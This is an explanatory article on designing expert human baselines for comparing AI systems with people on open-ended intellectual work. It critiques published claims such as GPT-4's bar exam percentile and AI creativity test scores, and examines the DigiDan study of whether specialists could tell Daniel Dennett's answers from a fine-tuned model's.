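# How to build expert human baselines for judging AI on open-ended intellectual work

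## What a human baseline is, and why claims of elite performance need one

A human baseline is a measure of people's performance on a task that researchers compare with an AI system's. On a multiple-choice exam, the baseline is a score, and people rarely argue about what it means. Open-ended intellectual work, such as a philosophical essay, a short story or a research plan, has no answer key. Comparisons on this kind of work depend on which people took part, how they worked and who compared the results. Public claims that AI has reached the level of leading experts often omit all of these details.

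On 2 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an energy conference in Abu Dhabi that AI at the start of the year was "mostly not as smart as our smartest scientist" and that "now it's mostly smarter than them". As quoted in The Express Tribune's *AI models mostly smarter than top scientists, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026), he named no test, task or group of scientists. The story came from the Turkish state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı. Its Turkish version, *OpenAI CEO'su Altman yapay zekanın şu an çoğu bilim insanından zeki olduğunu savundu*, reports him as saying that AI is now smarter than most scientists, which is a far weaker claim than being smarter than the smartest ones. The word "mostly" allows both readings, but a measured comparison would have required specifying which scientists AI was compared with.

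OpenAI gave readers more to check when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Altman told journalists, as Fortune (2025) reported, that the model "really feels like talking to a PhD-level expert in any topic", and the BBC, in *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*, took the claim to cover writing as well as coding. The company's announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), promised "expert-level intelligence" and writing with "literary depth and rhythm". Most of the evidence in it involves no human performance at all:

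- For writing, OpenAI put samples from GPT-5 next to samples from GPT-4o, its own earlier model.
- For mathematics it reported a score on a test with known answers, 94.6% on the 2025 AIME, a competition for school students.
- Outside experts compared answers to more than 1,000 real-world prompts and preferred one side 67.8% of the time, but both sides were versions of GPT-5.
- On an internal benchmark of knowledge work in more than 40 occupations, GPT-5 was "comparable to or better than experts in roughly half the cases".

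The last item does rest on a human baseline. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement who those experts were, how long they had or who judged the work. The fields it named (law, logistics, sales and engineering) are also not closely related to literary depth.

A year later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* described the company's next major model as "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world" and cited record scores on benchmarks such as FrontierMath Tier 4. A record score ranks a model against other models, but the launch slogan, "Welcome to the AGI era", was again a claim about people, because artificial general intelligence means roughly AI that matches people on all kinds of tasks. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) cautioned that nobody yet knew how well the model would handle advanced tasks in the real world without critical errors.

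In philosophy, a December 2024 headline on Daily Nous, a news site for the profession, quoted the claim *Gpt could easily get a PhD on any philosophical topic* (2024). One reader objected with a transcript of an OpenAI model failing variations on classic brainteasers. Brainteasers are convenient in an argument because they have right answers, but a doctoral thesis is the most open-ended examination a university sets, and neither side had made any comparison involving one.

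Any of these claims may be true. The trouble is that a reader can't tell what would count against them.

### Tests with an answer key and work without one

The method for building a human baseline is fairly settled for tasks with scorable answers. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind researchers, describes it. A large sample of people attempts the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools, and the researchers calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms. The baseline has to be sound because readers need it to interpret the system's score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by government evaluators from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, explains that a baseline lets a reader see whether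 a score of 10% is strong or poor.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Much of the field's experience comes from tasks with an answer key. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact match with a stored solution, while 13.0% used human ratings and 1.8% relied on human ratings alone.

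Exact matching doesn't work for essays, because two excellent essays on free will may reach opposite conclusions by different routes, and comparing them with a stored solution would mark one of them wrong. Someone has to judge their quality instead. Burnell and colleagues, discussing creativity, acknowledge that quality is "highly subjective and domain specific", most of all when a work has entirely new features. This is a problem because new features are a large part of what people admire in the best work.

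Judges also disagree with one another, and their standards can change. Yibo Meng and three co-authors asked 16 philosophy scholars to assess anonymised answers to philosophical questions and interviewed them over three years, a study Weinberg (2026) described in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*. As the scholars came to recognise the formal competence of generative AI, they became stricter about what they would call genuinely philosophical thinking. The group was small, and the stricter standard may be better informed, but a rating from the third year of such a study may not mean what the same rating meant in the first. Having the same judges assess human work at the same time gives some protection, because any change in their standards then applies to both the human and the AI work.

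Time is also a problem. People can sit an exam in an afternoon under the same conditions as a machine, but the papers that establish a philosopher's reputation usually take months or years, with colleagues raising objections and referees demanding changes. A baseline of essays that philosophers wrote in an afternoon measures a real ability, but hardly the one most people have in mind when they speak of leading thinkers.

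An open problem in mathematics already has a human baseline of a kind, since experts have tried to solve it and failed, and a computer can check a proof. Mathematicians can also judge a result separately from its prose. *Those OpenAI Math Results* (Weinberg, 2026) relays the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz's reaction to a large batch of AI-generated results that OpenAI released in October 2026. She described the work as "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", but added that there was a lot to learn from it. A philosophical essay or a short story allows much less of this separation, if any, because the writing is a good part of what the judge assesses.

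### The terms, in one imagined study

Suppose a team wants to know whether a model writes philosophy as well as working philosophers do. The team asks 40 philosophers and the model whether a promise still binds after circumstances have changed.

An *author* is a person or AI system that produces a work for judgement, so the study has 41 authors. A *judge* is a person who compares, rates or tries to identify the works without knowing who made them. The judges here are 20 ethicists who wrote none of the essays. Judges must be people because an AI's ratings can differ sharply from a person's. In *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest*, a critic who read the results of that contest for AI-written stories found the work "not especially good", while ChatGPT rated it very highly.

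The *reference population* is the group of people that a baseline represents. In the imagined study, that group is working philosophers, and 40 volunteers from a single department would represent them poorly. Burnell and colleagues chose adults with at least an upper secondary education, which suits a study of general cognitive ability, but the team would learn almost nothing about philosophers from such a sample. Burnell and colleagues also ask for further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions from a system scoring in the 99th percentile of a sample like theirs.

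A *norm-referenced score* compares a performance with other people's. If the judges rank the model's essay above 30 of the 40 human essays, it has outperformed 75% of the sample. A *criterion-referenced score* records whether a performance meets a stated standard. If the judges agree that the essay deserves publication in a particular journal, that verdict would stand even if all 40 philosophers had written something better. The psychologist Robert Glaser drew this distinction for educational testing in a 1963 article, *Instructional Technology and the Measurement of Learning Outcomes*. In a classroom, pupils' ranks show how they compare with each other but not whether any of them can do long division.

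Claims about AI can also be of either kind. "Smarter than our smartest scientist" is norm-referenced, while "PhD-level" sounds more like a criterion, the standard at which examiners pass a thesis. OpenAI's HealthBench, which the company used for GPT-5, is criterion-referenced. Physicians defined the criteria for a good answer, and a model's score on them does not show how a physician would have done. A system can match much published writing and still fall short of a standard worth caring about. The critic of the story contest gave both kinds of verdict, finding the work neither slop nor especially good and then remarking that "the same is true of much human fiction".

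*Blinding* means hiding authorship from the judges. Removing the names is easy, but a *tell*, a surface feature such as punctuation that has no bearing on quality, can still reveal who wrote the work. In an *identification test*, the judges try to say which work is human and which is machine-made, for example by picking the model's essay out of a pair, where guessing succeeds half the time. In a harder version, experts on the philosopher Daniel Dennett tried to pick out his answer from among several written by a language model. In a *preference test*, the judges say which of two works is better, again without knowing who wrote them.

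*Elicitation* covers the time, tools, incentives and instructions that bring out a human's or AI system's best performance. Philosophers might need perhaps three months, a library and a large fee. Burnell and colleagues want people and AI systems to work under the same conditions, but the International Network allows evaluators to vary the instructions between models when the aim is to find out what a model can do, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about its abilities. It asks them to keep the scoring constant. The second approach seems better for elite work, since a two-hour limit would severely hamper most philosophers but not a language model, and a short instruction that is enough for a philosopher may leave much of a model's ability unused. Developers already spend heavily on eliciting their systems' best work. Clay (2026), in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than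 Us*, put the usage of Pensatura, a prototype philosophy system, at around 2 billion tokens (fragments of words) a day.

### Three claims that people run together

The claim that a model's work "cannot be told from expert work" is about whether judges can sort works by origin, and an identification test can check it. If the ethicists do no better than chance, the model may have written an excellent essay, or a competent but forgettable one like some of those by the 40 philosophers, or the judges may have been careless. A model can also fail the test with useful work. Moshkovitz thought that the OpenAI manuscripts read as if the writer were "on psychedelics", and a judge would presumably have picked them out at once, but mathematicians could still learn from them.

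A preference test supports the claim that a model's work "is preferred to expert work" only for the works and judges in the test, and how much the claim means depends on which human works were included. Suppose a model is compared with ten human essays, beating nine solid ones and losing to one outstanding one. Its 90% win rate would be reported as superhuman, even though it lost to the only essay anyone would have remembered. A preference also doesn't show how good either work is. Experts chose GPT-5 pro over another model in the same family 67.8% of the time, which ranked the two sets of answers, but both could have been excellent or poor.

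When people hear that a model matches leading thinkers, they usually take it to mean that its work is as good as the best in the field. This is the most demanding interpretation. The comparison set has to include some of the best work, produced in the conditions that such work needs. The judges have to be able to recognise the best work, and they have to know the literature because they can't assess originality from the text alone. A fluent essay that rebuilt a famous argument from the 1970s could pass for an expert's and win most of its pairings, but a specialist would still say that it added nothing. To conclude that the model's work is "as good as" the best, the team also has to say in advance how small a difference would count as none.

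It is tempting to infer the third claim from the first because the first is much easier to test. Some developers openly aim for the third. Clay wants Pensatura to meet "a standard demanding enough to challenge the best philosophers working on the question", and asks philosophers to help work out the conditions under which such a system would count as a success. Clay is right to ask for this, and those conditions have to be settled before anyone measures the system's performance.

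### The order of decisions

The International Network tells evaluators to settle first why they are running an evaluation and then exactly what they want to measure, because the purpose shapes everything after it. Its guidance leaves out assessments that need expert judges, but the same logic carries over. For a study of open-ended expert work, a workable order is:

1. Choose which of the three claims the study will test, and write it down as a sentence that could turn out false.
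2. Name the reference population, and decide whether typical members or the best ones will supply the work.
3. Set the task, and fix what the judges will decide: origin, preference, or whether a work meets a stated standard.
4. Plan the elicitation for the human authors and for the AI system, including time, tools and pay.
5. Decide how to hide authorship and what knowledge the judges need.
6. Fix the smallest difference that would matter, and from it the number of authors, works and judges.
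7. Settle before any data arrive what the team will publish, including a result it did not hope for.

If the budget covers only 15 philosophers for a weekend each, the study can't support the third claim, and the designer should return to the first step and choose a smaller one. Changing later steps to rescue the larger claim rarely works. Once the philosophers have handed in their weekend essays, adding judges won't make those essays the best work in the field.

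## Which humans the AI is compared with

A percentile depends as much on the comparison group as on the performance. In the imagined study of promises, the model's essay ranked above 30 of the 40 philosophers' essays. The same essay might beat those of 1,000 randomly chosen adults and lose to those of the ten leading specialists on promising. Several of the best-known claims about AI are persuasive largely because of the group that someone happened to pick.

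### One bar exam score, four percentiles

In March 2023, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. Half of the marks are for multiple-choice questions and half for essays, and GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400. But the exam's administrators do not publish percentiles, and OpenAI did not explain where its figure came from.

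Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, went looking for the source. The best match was a chart for the February sitting of the Illinois exam, where a score of 300 reaches the 90th percentile. Most people who sit the exam in February failed it the previous July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters, and repeaters score well below first-timers. Martínez then placed GPT-4's score among other groups:

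| Group of test-takers | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

He had to estimate the last two rows. For the whole exam, he assumed that first-timers' scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 287.6, inferred its spread from New York's pass rates, and excluded everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. His abstract puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile of those who passed, but in his tables that percentile corresponds to a score of 300, so the 45th looks right.

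Each row compares GPT-4 with a different group of people. For a reader who took "top 10%" to mean "better than most lawyers", the relevant row is the last, where GPT-4 is slightly below the middle. Its percentile rank falls furthest on the essays, the open-ended half of the exam, from the 69th percentile to the 15th. Even that figure is uncertain, because the lawyers who marked GPT-4's essays had no official rubric or reported training in bar exam grading, and at first they knew which essays were the model's. The researchers who ran the simulated exam rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

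GPT-4's percentile also depended on the prompt. When Martínez gave it the multiple-choice questions with a bare instruction, it reached the 48th percentile of those who passed, and with worked examples and a fuller instruction it reached the 82nd. Newer models have replaced GPT-4, so these numbers don't describe current AI, but anyone who reports a percentile can still make the same mistake.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses a more recent study, in which an AI system correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 published hospital cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The cases were extreme, the physicians were generalists, and the researchers had barred them from using search engines or asking colleagues. A generalist who met such a patient would look things up and probably call a specialist. The baseline measured how well generalists diagnose from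 memory, so it is a poor guide to how well doctors diagnose difficult cases in practice.

### When a human test is given to a machine

Even a well-chosen group doesn't help if the test measures different things in people and machines. A University of Montana press release, *AI Tests Into Top 1% for Original Creative Thinking* (Shimek, July 2023), announced that AI could match "the top 1% of human thinkers" on a standard creativity test. The study behind it, *The originality of machines* (Guzik, Byrge and Gilde, 2023), gave GPT-4 the verbal part of the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, whose six activities include improving a product, listing unusual uses for an object and imagining the results of an impossible event. Scorers record how many relevant answers there are (fluency), how many kinds (flexibility) and how rare the answers are (originality).

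The study scored the answers carefully. Research assistants copied out GPT-4's answers by hand, and professional scorers marked them together with 24 students' answers without knowing which were which. All eight of GPT-4's attempts scored at the 99th percentile for fluency and originality, and between the 93rd and 99th for flexibility.

The "human thinkers" were 2,718 college-level students whose results the test's publisher had compiled in 2016. The students in the study had a time limit, whereas GPT-4 had none and stopped only at the test's cap on the number of answers. A person's fluency under time pressure reflects how readily ideas come, but a language model can fill a page in seconds, so its fluency score shows little more than that it kept producing answers. The originality score has the same problem, because a longer list has more room for rare answers. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language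 Models peaked?* (Haase, Hanel and Pokutta, 2025) points out that originality scores tend to rise with fluency.

Psychologists have a name for the property that a test needs before anyone can compare two groups with it: measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, set out the standard definition. Let $X$ be the test score, $\xi$ the underlying trait (originality, say) and $g$ the group. The test is invariant if

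$$F(X \mid \xi, g) = F(X \mid \xi)$$

where $F$ is the distribution of scores. In words, two test-takers with the same amount of the trait have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. The usual model of a single test item shows how this can fail:

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the score that the item yields regardless of the trait, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the item reflects the trait, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. Unlimited time raises $\alpha_i$ for the machine on every fluency item, so the machine can match a person's score with less of the trait, or with none. Sühr and colleagues compare this to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may well display a number even though the arm has no heart.

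Another popular test, the Divergent Association Task, provides direct evidence of this kind of failure. Test-takers list ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, and a program scores the average distance in meaning between them. People who score high also tend to do well on other creativity tests. But in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) found that no family of models scored higher than lists of nouns drawn at random from a dictionary database. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) wrote a short algorithm that scored 94.1, compared with averages of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for models.

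Schapiro and colleagues also found that GPT-5.4, the highest-scoring model, put "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. Among the 100,000 people in Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, the most common word was "car", which appeared in 1.4% of lists. A model can earn a high score every time it takes the test by repeating one good list, and the score doesn't measure whether it can produce a different good list.

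Schapiro and colleagues found that models with higher scores on the noun task also did better on three creative-writing benchmarks (correlations of 0.49 to 0.76), and the link held after they allowed for general ability. The test can therefore help to rank models against each other, so Sühr and colleagues' conclusion that researchers should stop giving human tests to AI altogether seems too sweeping. But these results don't show that a score of 80 means the same for a model as for a person.

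Abilities also cluster differently in people and models. In *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) gave both groups the same five creative tasks and found that a model's results on one task predicted its results on the others better than a person's did. Someone who invents good metaphors may be bad at design problems, so a high score on metaphors is weaker evidence of other creative abilities in a person than in a model.

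For essays and stories, researchers can partly avoid the problem by making claims only about the works, such as "Judges preferred this essay to those of 30 philosophers." To claim that "the model is a more original thinker than 30 philosophers," they would have to assume that the model and the philosophers share a trait, and nobody has yet supplied the evidence of invariance needed to support that.

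### Beating the average person

Early comparisons of people and language models mostly reported averages. *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task* (Koivisto and Grassini, 2023) asked 256 people and three chatbots for unusual uses of everyday objects. The chatbots did better on average, largely because people produced some poor ideas, but the best human ideas matched or exceeded the chatbots'. *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* (Hubert, Awa and Zabelina, 2024) found GPT-4 more original than 151 people on three tasks. A later review, *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, treats the size of that advantage as an upper bound, because GPT-4 produced as many answers as it could before the researchers cut its lists to the length of each person's, and the tasks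 were old enough to have been in its training data.

The conditions people worked under also mattered. *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI* replicated Koivisto and Grassini's study but changed the instructions and the time allowed, because the researchers thought the originals had put people at a disadvantage. AI still had the higher average, but its lead on the best ideas was no longer significant.

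In early 2025, Haase and colleagues tested 14 models on the same kind of task. Every model beat the average person, but only 3 of 1,061 responses reached the top tenth of human scores, compared with about 106 expected from the same number of typical human responses. Part of this gap may be an artefact of the scoring. The researchers asked for 100 uses at a time and, judging by the number of responses, each one seems to have been a whole list with a single overall score. Averaging over a long list pulls the score towards the middle, so a list could contain several brilliant ideas and still miss the top tenth.

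The largest comparison, by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, used the noun task and models released up to June 2025. Several models beat the average of the 100,000 people, but none matched the average of the top half. If scores follow a normal distribution, the top half's average is 0.80 standard deviations above the overall mean, at about the 79th percentile, and the top tenth's average is at about the 96th. A model could therefore outscore three-quarters of people and still score below the top half's average. GPT-4 at its best setting outscored 72%. In *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, Chen and Ding (2023) had earlier reported that GPT-4 outscored 96% of people on the same task with a different setting.

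Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also chose the top groups by their scores on this same test, while each model's average covered all 500 of its answers. Some people were in the top tenth partly through luck. If scores from two sittings correlated at 0.7, the same people's average score the second time would be at about the 89th percentile. A fairer comparison would choose the best people on other evidence, or have them sit the test again and use only the second score.

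More recent results still show some people ahead of AI on some tasks. When Beaty and colleagues compared 201 people with 80 sets of model answers in July 2026, the best person beat the best model. The strongest models in their benchmark were from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Newer models have since replaced them, so that lead may have gone.

### Ceilings and thin data at the top

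Most tests are least precise at the top of the scale, where good philosophers differ from great ones. All eight of GPT-4's Torrance attempts were at the 99th percentile for originality, the highest on the publisher's scale. At least one of the 24 students reached it too. We can't tell from this result whether GPT-4 was just inside the top 1% or far beyond anyone who had ever taken the test, and a better model would have received the same percentile.

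Even when a test has no ceiling, few people in any sample score near the top. The top 1 per cent of the Torrance norm group is 27 students. Haase and colleagues compared models with the top tenth of a sample of 151 people, so about 15 people set the standard that the models nearly always missed. A few more or fewer talented volunteers would have changed that standard.

A sample may not include any exceptional people. If one adult in 1,000 has some rare ability, a random sample of 151 adults has a 14% chance of including at least one such person. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring an AI system to match the highest score in their sample, and noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

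Suppose the model's essay in the imagined study had beaten those of all 40 philosophers, and that they were a random sample of the profession. If 7% of all philosophers could write a better essay, a sample of 40 would still include none of them about one time in twenty. So beating all 40 wouldn't establish, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the model is in the top 5%. To support "top 1%" at that level, the model would have to beat about 300 randomly chosen philosophers without losing to any.

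### A high percentile can be poor work

A percentile only ranks an AI's work against the human work in the sample. *PainterBench* (2026) compared ratings of drawings by 14 models with ratings of human drawings. The average AI drawing was at the 83rd percentile for creativity and the 36th for recognisability. Someone could cite either figure alone, but neither shows whether the drawings were any good, because both depend on how well the people in the sample could draw.

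The random lists of nouns are an extreme case, since they outscored the models even though nobody had come up with an idea to produce them. Conversely, work that ranks low in a strong group may still be good. An essay at the 15th percentile of work by the world's best philosophers, for example, might be excellent.

GPT-4's reported bar exam score of 298 was above 270, the most common pass mark. This result is criterion-referenced, meaning it doesn't depend on how other candidates did, so it stays the same in all four rows of Martínez's table. A study of essays needs a similar measure, such as the judges' verdict on whether each essay deserves publication.

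### Three choices of reference population

Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. They want to cover the full range of human ability, but also to measure abilities that usually develop only in adulthood and with schooling. Because this population is clearly defined, researchers can sample it properly, and another team can repeat the study with new people. An AI system that falls below the median on any of their ten faculties, such as memory or social cognition, probably has a weakness that matters in practice. However, most of the sample will never have attempted specialist work such as philosophy.

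Google DeepMind's earlier scheme, Levels of AGI (2023), compares AI with skilled adults instead. A system is "Competent" if it reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th, "Virtuoso" at the 99th and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. This avoids counting people who have never attempted the task, and the labels are easy to understand. However, the standard each label sets depends on who counts as skilled. For writing in English, Levels of AGI includes adults who are literate and fluent in the language. The 90th percentile of that group is a capable writer, but probably not what most readers would call an expert, and certainly not a leading novelist. If "skilled" meant published novelists, the same label would set a much higher bar. The top level also can't be established from a sample, because it requires the system to outperform everyone.

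An elite sample is the natural choice for a claim about leading thinkers. In *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025), researchers compared models with two groups on a word-association test. Twenty leading models showed no significant difference from a representative sample of American adults, but professional actors scored higher than every other group. Both "AI matches humans" and "AI falls short of humans" would be fair headlines for the one experiment. (The absence of a significant difference is also weaker than evidence that two groups are equal.)

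Samples of elite experts are small, there is no agreed list of great philosophers to draw from at random, and the most distinguished people are the most likely to decline. Researchers may then use a substitute, such as students on graduate writing programmes in place of famous authors. This may be reasonable, but the study's claims then have to be about the people actually studied.

The best way to test whether AI matches leading thinkers is probably to compare it with two samples, one of typical professionals and one of people with an outstanding record, chosen without reference to the test. The typical group helps interpret the elite group's result. If judges rate celebrated philosophers' essays no higher than typical philosophers' essays, either the task doesn't bring out what makes the celebrated philosophers great or the judges can't recognize it. A tie between the model and the celebrated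 group would then be very little evidence that the model matches them.

### The best of how many?

Researchers sometimes compare AI with the best human attempt instead of using percentiles, as the TasteVal test of AI research skill does with its recruited experts. This standard is harder to meet when more people have attempted the task.

Take two people at random from a population whose scores follow a normal distribution. The better score equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average gap between two such scores is $2/\sqrt{\pi}$, or 1.13 standard deviations, so the better of the two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the population mean. For $n$ people the expected best is

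$$E_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, n \, \varphi(x) \, \Phi(x)^{n-1} \, dx$$

where $\varphi(x)$ is the height of the bell curve at $x$ and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of people below $x$. The formula adds up every possible top score, weighted by the chance that one of the $n$ people gets it and all the others fall below. It gives these values:

| People asked | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean | Percentile of that score |
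|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50th |
| 2 | 0.56 | 71st |
| 10 | 1.54 | 94th |
| 100 | 2.51 | 99.4th |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 99.94th |

If an AI is called "better than the best human" after a comparison with ten people, the claim is therefore roughly that it exceeds the 94th percentile of the population they came from. The best of 100 people would be almost a full standard deviation higher on average. The table assumes random sampling, and ten philosophers invited for their reputations would come from a group with a much higher mean. It also assumes a bell curve. If intellectual achievement has a longer tail, with a few people far ahead of everybody else, the best of a large group will be better than the table suggests, and a small sample will fall even further short of the best people in the population.

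The same arithmetic applies to an AI system that gets many attempts. Suppose a model's essays are as good on average as philosophers' essays and vary just as much. If the team generates 100 essays and submits the best, that essay will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, better than 99% of philosophers' single essays.

Two things reduce the advantage in practice. First, somebody has to recognise the best essay, and if their ratings correlate at only 0.5 with true quality, the expected gain halves to about 1.25. Second, a model's attempts may resemble one another, as GPT-5.4's lists of nouns did, in which case choosing the best one helps less.

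Letting the AI make multiple attempts can still be fair. Philosophers also discard drafts, and a user who can easily generate 100 essays may care only about the best one. But picking the best of 100 machine essays gives the AI the help of an editor, which a human who submits a single essay doesn't have. The team should therefore count attempts on both sides, and report who or what chose the winner and whether the chooser had any information that the other side lacked.

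### Stating the claim

OpenAI's bar exam claim could have read: "On a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, GPT-4 scored 298, above the most common pass mark of 270, and higher than an estimated 62% of first-time candidates and 45% of those who passed." This is less exciting than "top 10%", but a reader could check it. For open-ended work, where judges replace the answer key, the sentence needs a few more parts:

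> [System and version] did [task] with [time, tools and instructions]. It made [number] attempts, from which [person or program] chose the best. [Number] [members of the reference population, and how the team found them] did the same task with [time, tools and pay] and [number] attempts each. [Judges] ranked the system's work above [percentage and margin of error] of the people's works. [Percentage] of the system's works and [percentage] of the people's met [stated standard].

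## Blind studies in philosophy

Few researchers have shown judges philosophical writing by people and by AI without revealing which was which. Most of the evidence comes from two studies. In one, specialists tried to pick out a famous philosopher's answers from a language model's imitations. In the other, philosophy students and scholars graded answers by professors and by three generations of GPT. Neither study asked its human authors for anything like their best work, so the results are weaker evidence of expert-level philosophy by AI than they seem.

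### Could specialists recognise Daniel Dennett?

*Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) tested whether a machine could pass for Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher known for his work on consciousness, free will and religion. Dennett gave the researchers his digital archive, and in March 2022 they used 15 books and 269 articles from it to fine-tune GPT-3, then OpenAI's most powerful language model. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of texts, so that its output moves closer to their style and content.

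The team wrote ten questions on themes from Dennett's work, such as what a self is and whether animals can suffer. Dennett answered each one in 40 to 122 words before the model had produced anything. The team then collected four answers to each question from the model, which they nicknamed DigiDan.

The team never chose an answer for its quality, which matters because earlier demonstrations of GPT-3 had often shown only the best of many outputs. But they discarded answers more than five words shorter than Dennett's, one that described him in the third person, and one that might have offended people. For eight of the questions, they discarded at most two answers. They needed 16 attempts to get four answers long enough to match one of Dennett's longer replies, and 22 attempts for another.

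To remove clues to authorship, the team standardised the quotation marks and dashes, and cut each machine answer at the first full stop after it reached the target length. The cut may have introduced another clue, because Dennett's answers end where he wanted them to, at least two of them on a joke, while one of DigiDan's breaks off after its first example.

Three groups of judges took part. Dennett or Strasser nominated 25 experts on his work, 68% of whom had read more than 1,000 pages of it. Another 302 judges were readers of Eric Schwitzgebel's philosophy blog, and 45% of them had a PhD in philosophy. The other 98 were online participants with university degrees, most of whom had never taken a philosophy class. The judges saw each question with all five answers, picked the one they thought was Dennett's, and then rated every answer from 1 ("not at all like what Dennett might say") to 5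 ("exactly like"). The online participants, who mostly hadn't heard of Dennett, looked for "the actual human philosopher" instead and saw only five of the questions.

| Judges | Correct picks (guessing gives 20%) | Mean rating, Dennett | Mean rating, DigiDan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Dennett experts | 51% | 3.73 | 2.34 |
| 302 blog readers | 48% | 3.60 | 2.65 |
| 98 online participants | 24% | 3.11 | 3.08 |

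The team had predicted that the experts would get at least 80% right. They got 51%, which is still far better than the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The online participants' score was statistically indistinguishable from chance. The experts did not detectably outperform the blog readers, only 18% of whom had read 1,000 pages of Dennett. Some philosophical background seems to have helped a great deal, while years of reading Dennett seem to have added very little.

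The 95% confidence interval for the experts' success rate runs from 42% to 60%. It accounts for uncertainty from the choice of experts but not from the choice of questions, although the success rate ranged from 80% on the easiest question to 20% on the hardest. If we treat the ten questions as a random sample of those the team could have asked Dennett, a rough calculation widens the interval to at least 36% to 65%.

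#### "Dave", "Jerry" and the robot

The experts scored highest on the two questions about the philosophers David Chalmers (80%) and Jerry Fodor (76%). They averaged 44% on the other eight. Dennett knew both men and called them "Dave" and "Jerry", while DigiDan used their surnames, except in one answer that used only pronouns. Some judges told the team afterwards that they had noticed this. Cleaning up punctuation couldn't have removed the clue because it was in the content of Dennett's answers, so someone would have had to read the answers looking for it.

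The hardest question was whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs, and whether people differ in some important way from a chess computer, to which we attribute beliefs as a convenient fiction. Dennett replied that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they aren't autonomous agents, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs was still to "have a baby". Five of the 25 experts picked this answer, the rate expected from guessing. Eleven picked a DigiDan answer that attributed beliefs to some existing robots and cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Eight picked another DigiDan answer, about chess computers.

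The experts had a good reason for their mistake, because Dennett's reply seemed to conflict with his early work. There he had argued that we can treat a system as having beliefs when doing so predicts its behaviour, an approach he called the intentional stance. He later told the team he wished he had added a sentence, since he did regard chess computers as very limited agents. The online participants, who knew nothing of this history, did better than the experts on the robot question, with 18 out of 47 correct.

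Experts trying to recognise Dennett tend to look for the Dennett of the books, and DigiDan's answers may have been closer to that than his own. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest DigiDan might be a "supernormal" Dennett, more prone to his favourite phrases than he was. Their counts fit this idea. For every 1,000 words, DigiDan's answers contained about 38 different five-word strings from Dennett's published work, against 24 for Dennett's own answers. The overlaps were mostly stock phrases, and a plagiarism checker found no passage that resembled the training texts, so the model wasn't simply copying.

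An identification test of this kind favours the answer most typical of an author's past work, so a philosopher who changes his mind, or says something he has never said before, becomes harder to recognise. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use such a test to study leading thinkers.

#### One author and a paragraph at a time

Schwitzgebel and colleagues treat indistinguishability as an indirect measure of quality, and judge the quality of DigiDan's output to be "often very high indeed". Their data support a more modest conclusion. The experts' average rating of DigiDan's answers was 2.34, between "a little" and "somewhat" like what Dennett might say. No expert picked 9 of the 40 machine answers as Dennett's, including one that compared mistreating an animal to mistreating a stone. Nobody asked the judges whether any answer was good philosophy, so the study can't show that either DigiDan's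 or Dennett's answers were good.

The chess-computer answer that eight experts chose illustrates the problem. It denies that the computer has some wonderful inner representation that we lack, although nobody had suggested that it did, and the team points out that few people would make that mistake. The experts overlooked this needless denial, possibly because the answer sounded so much like Dennett.

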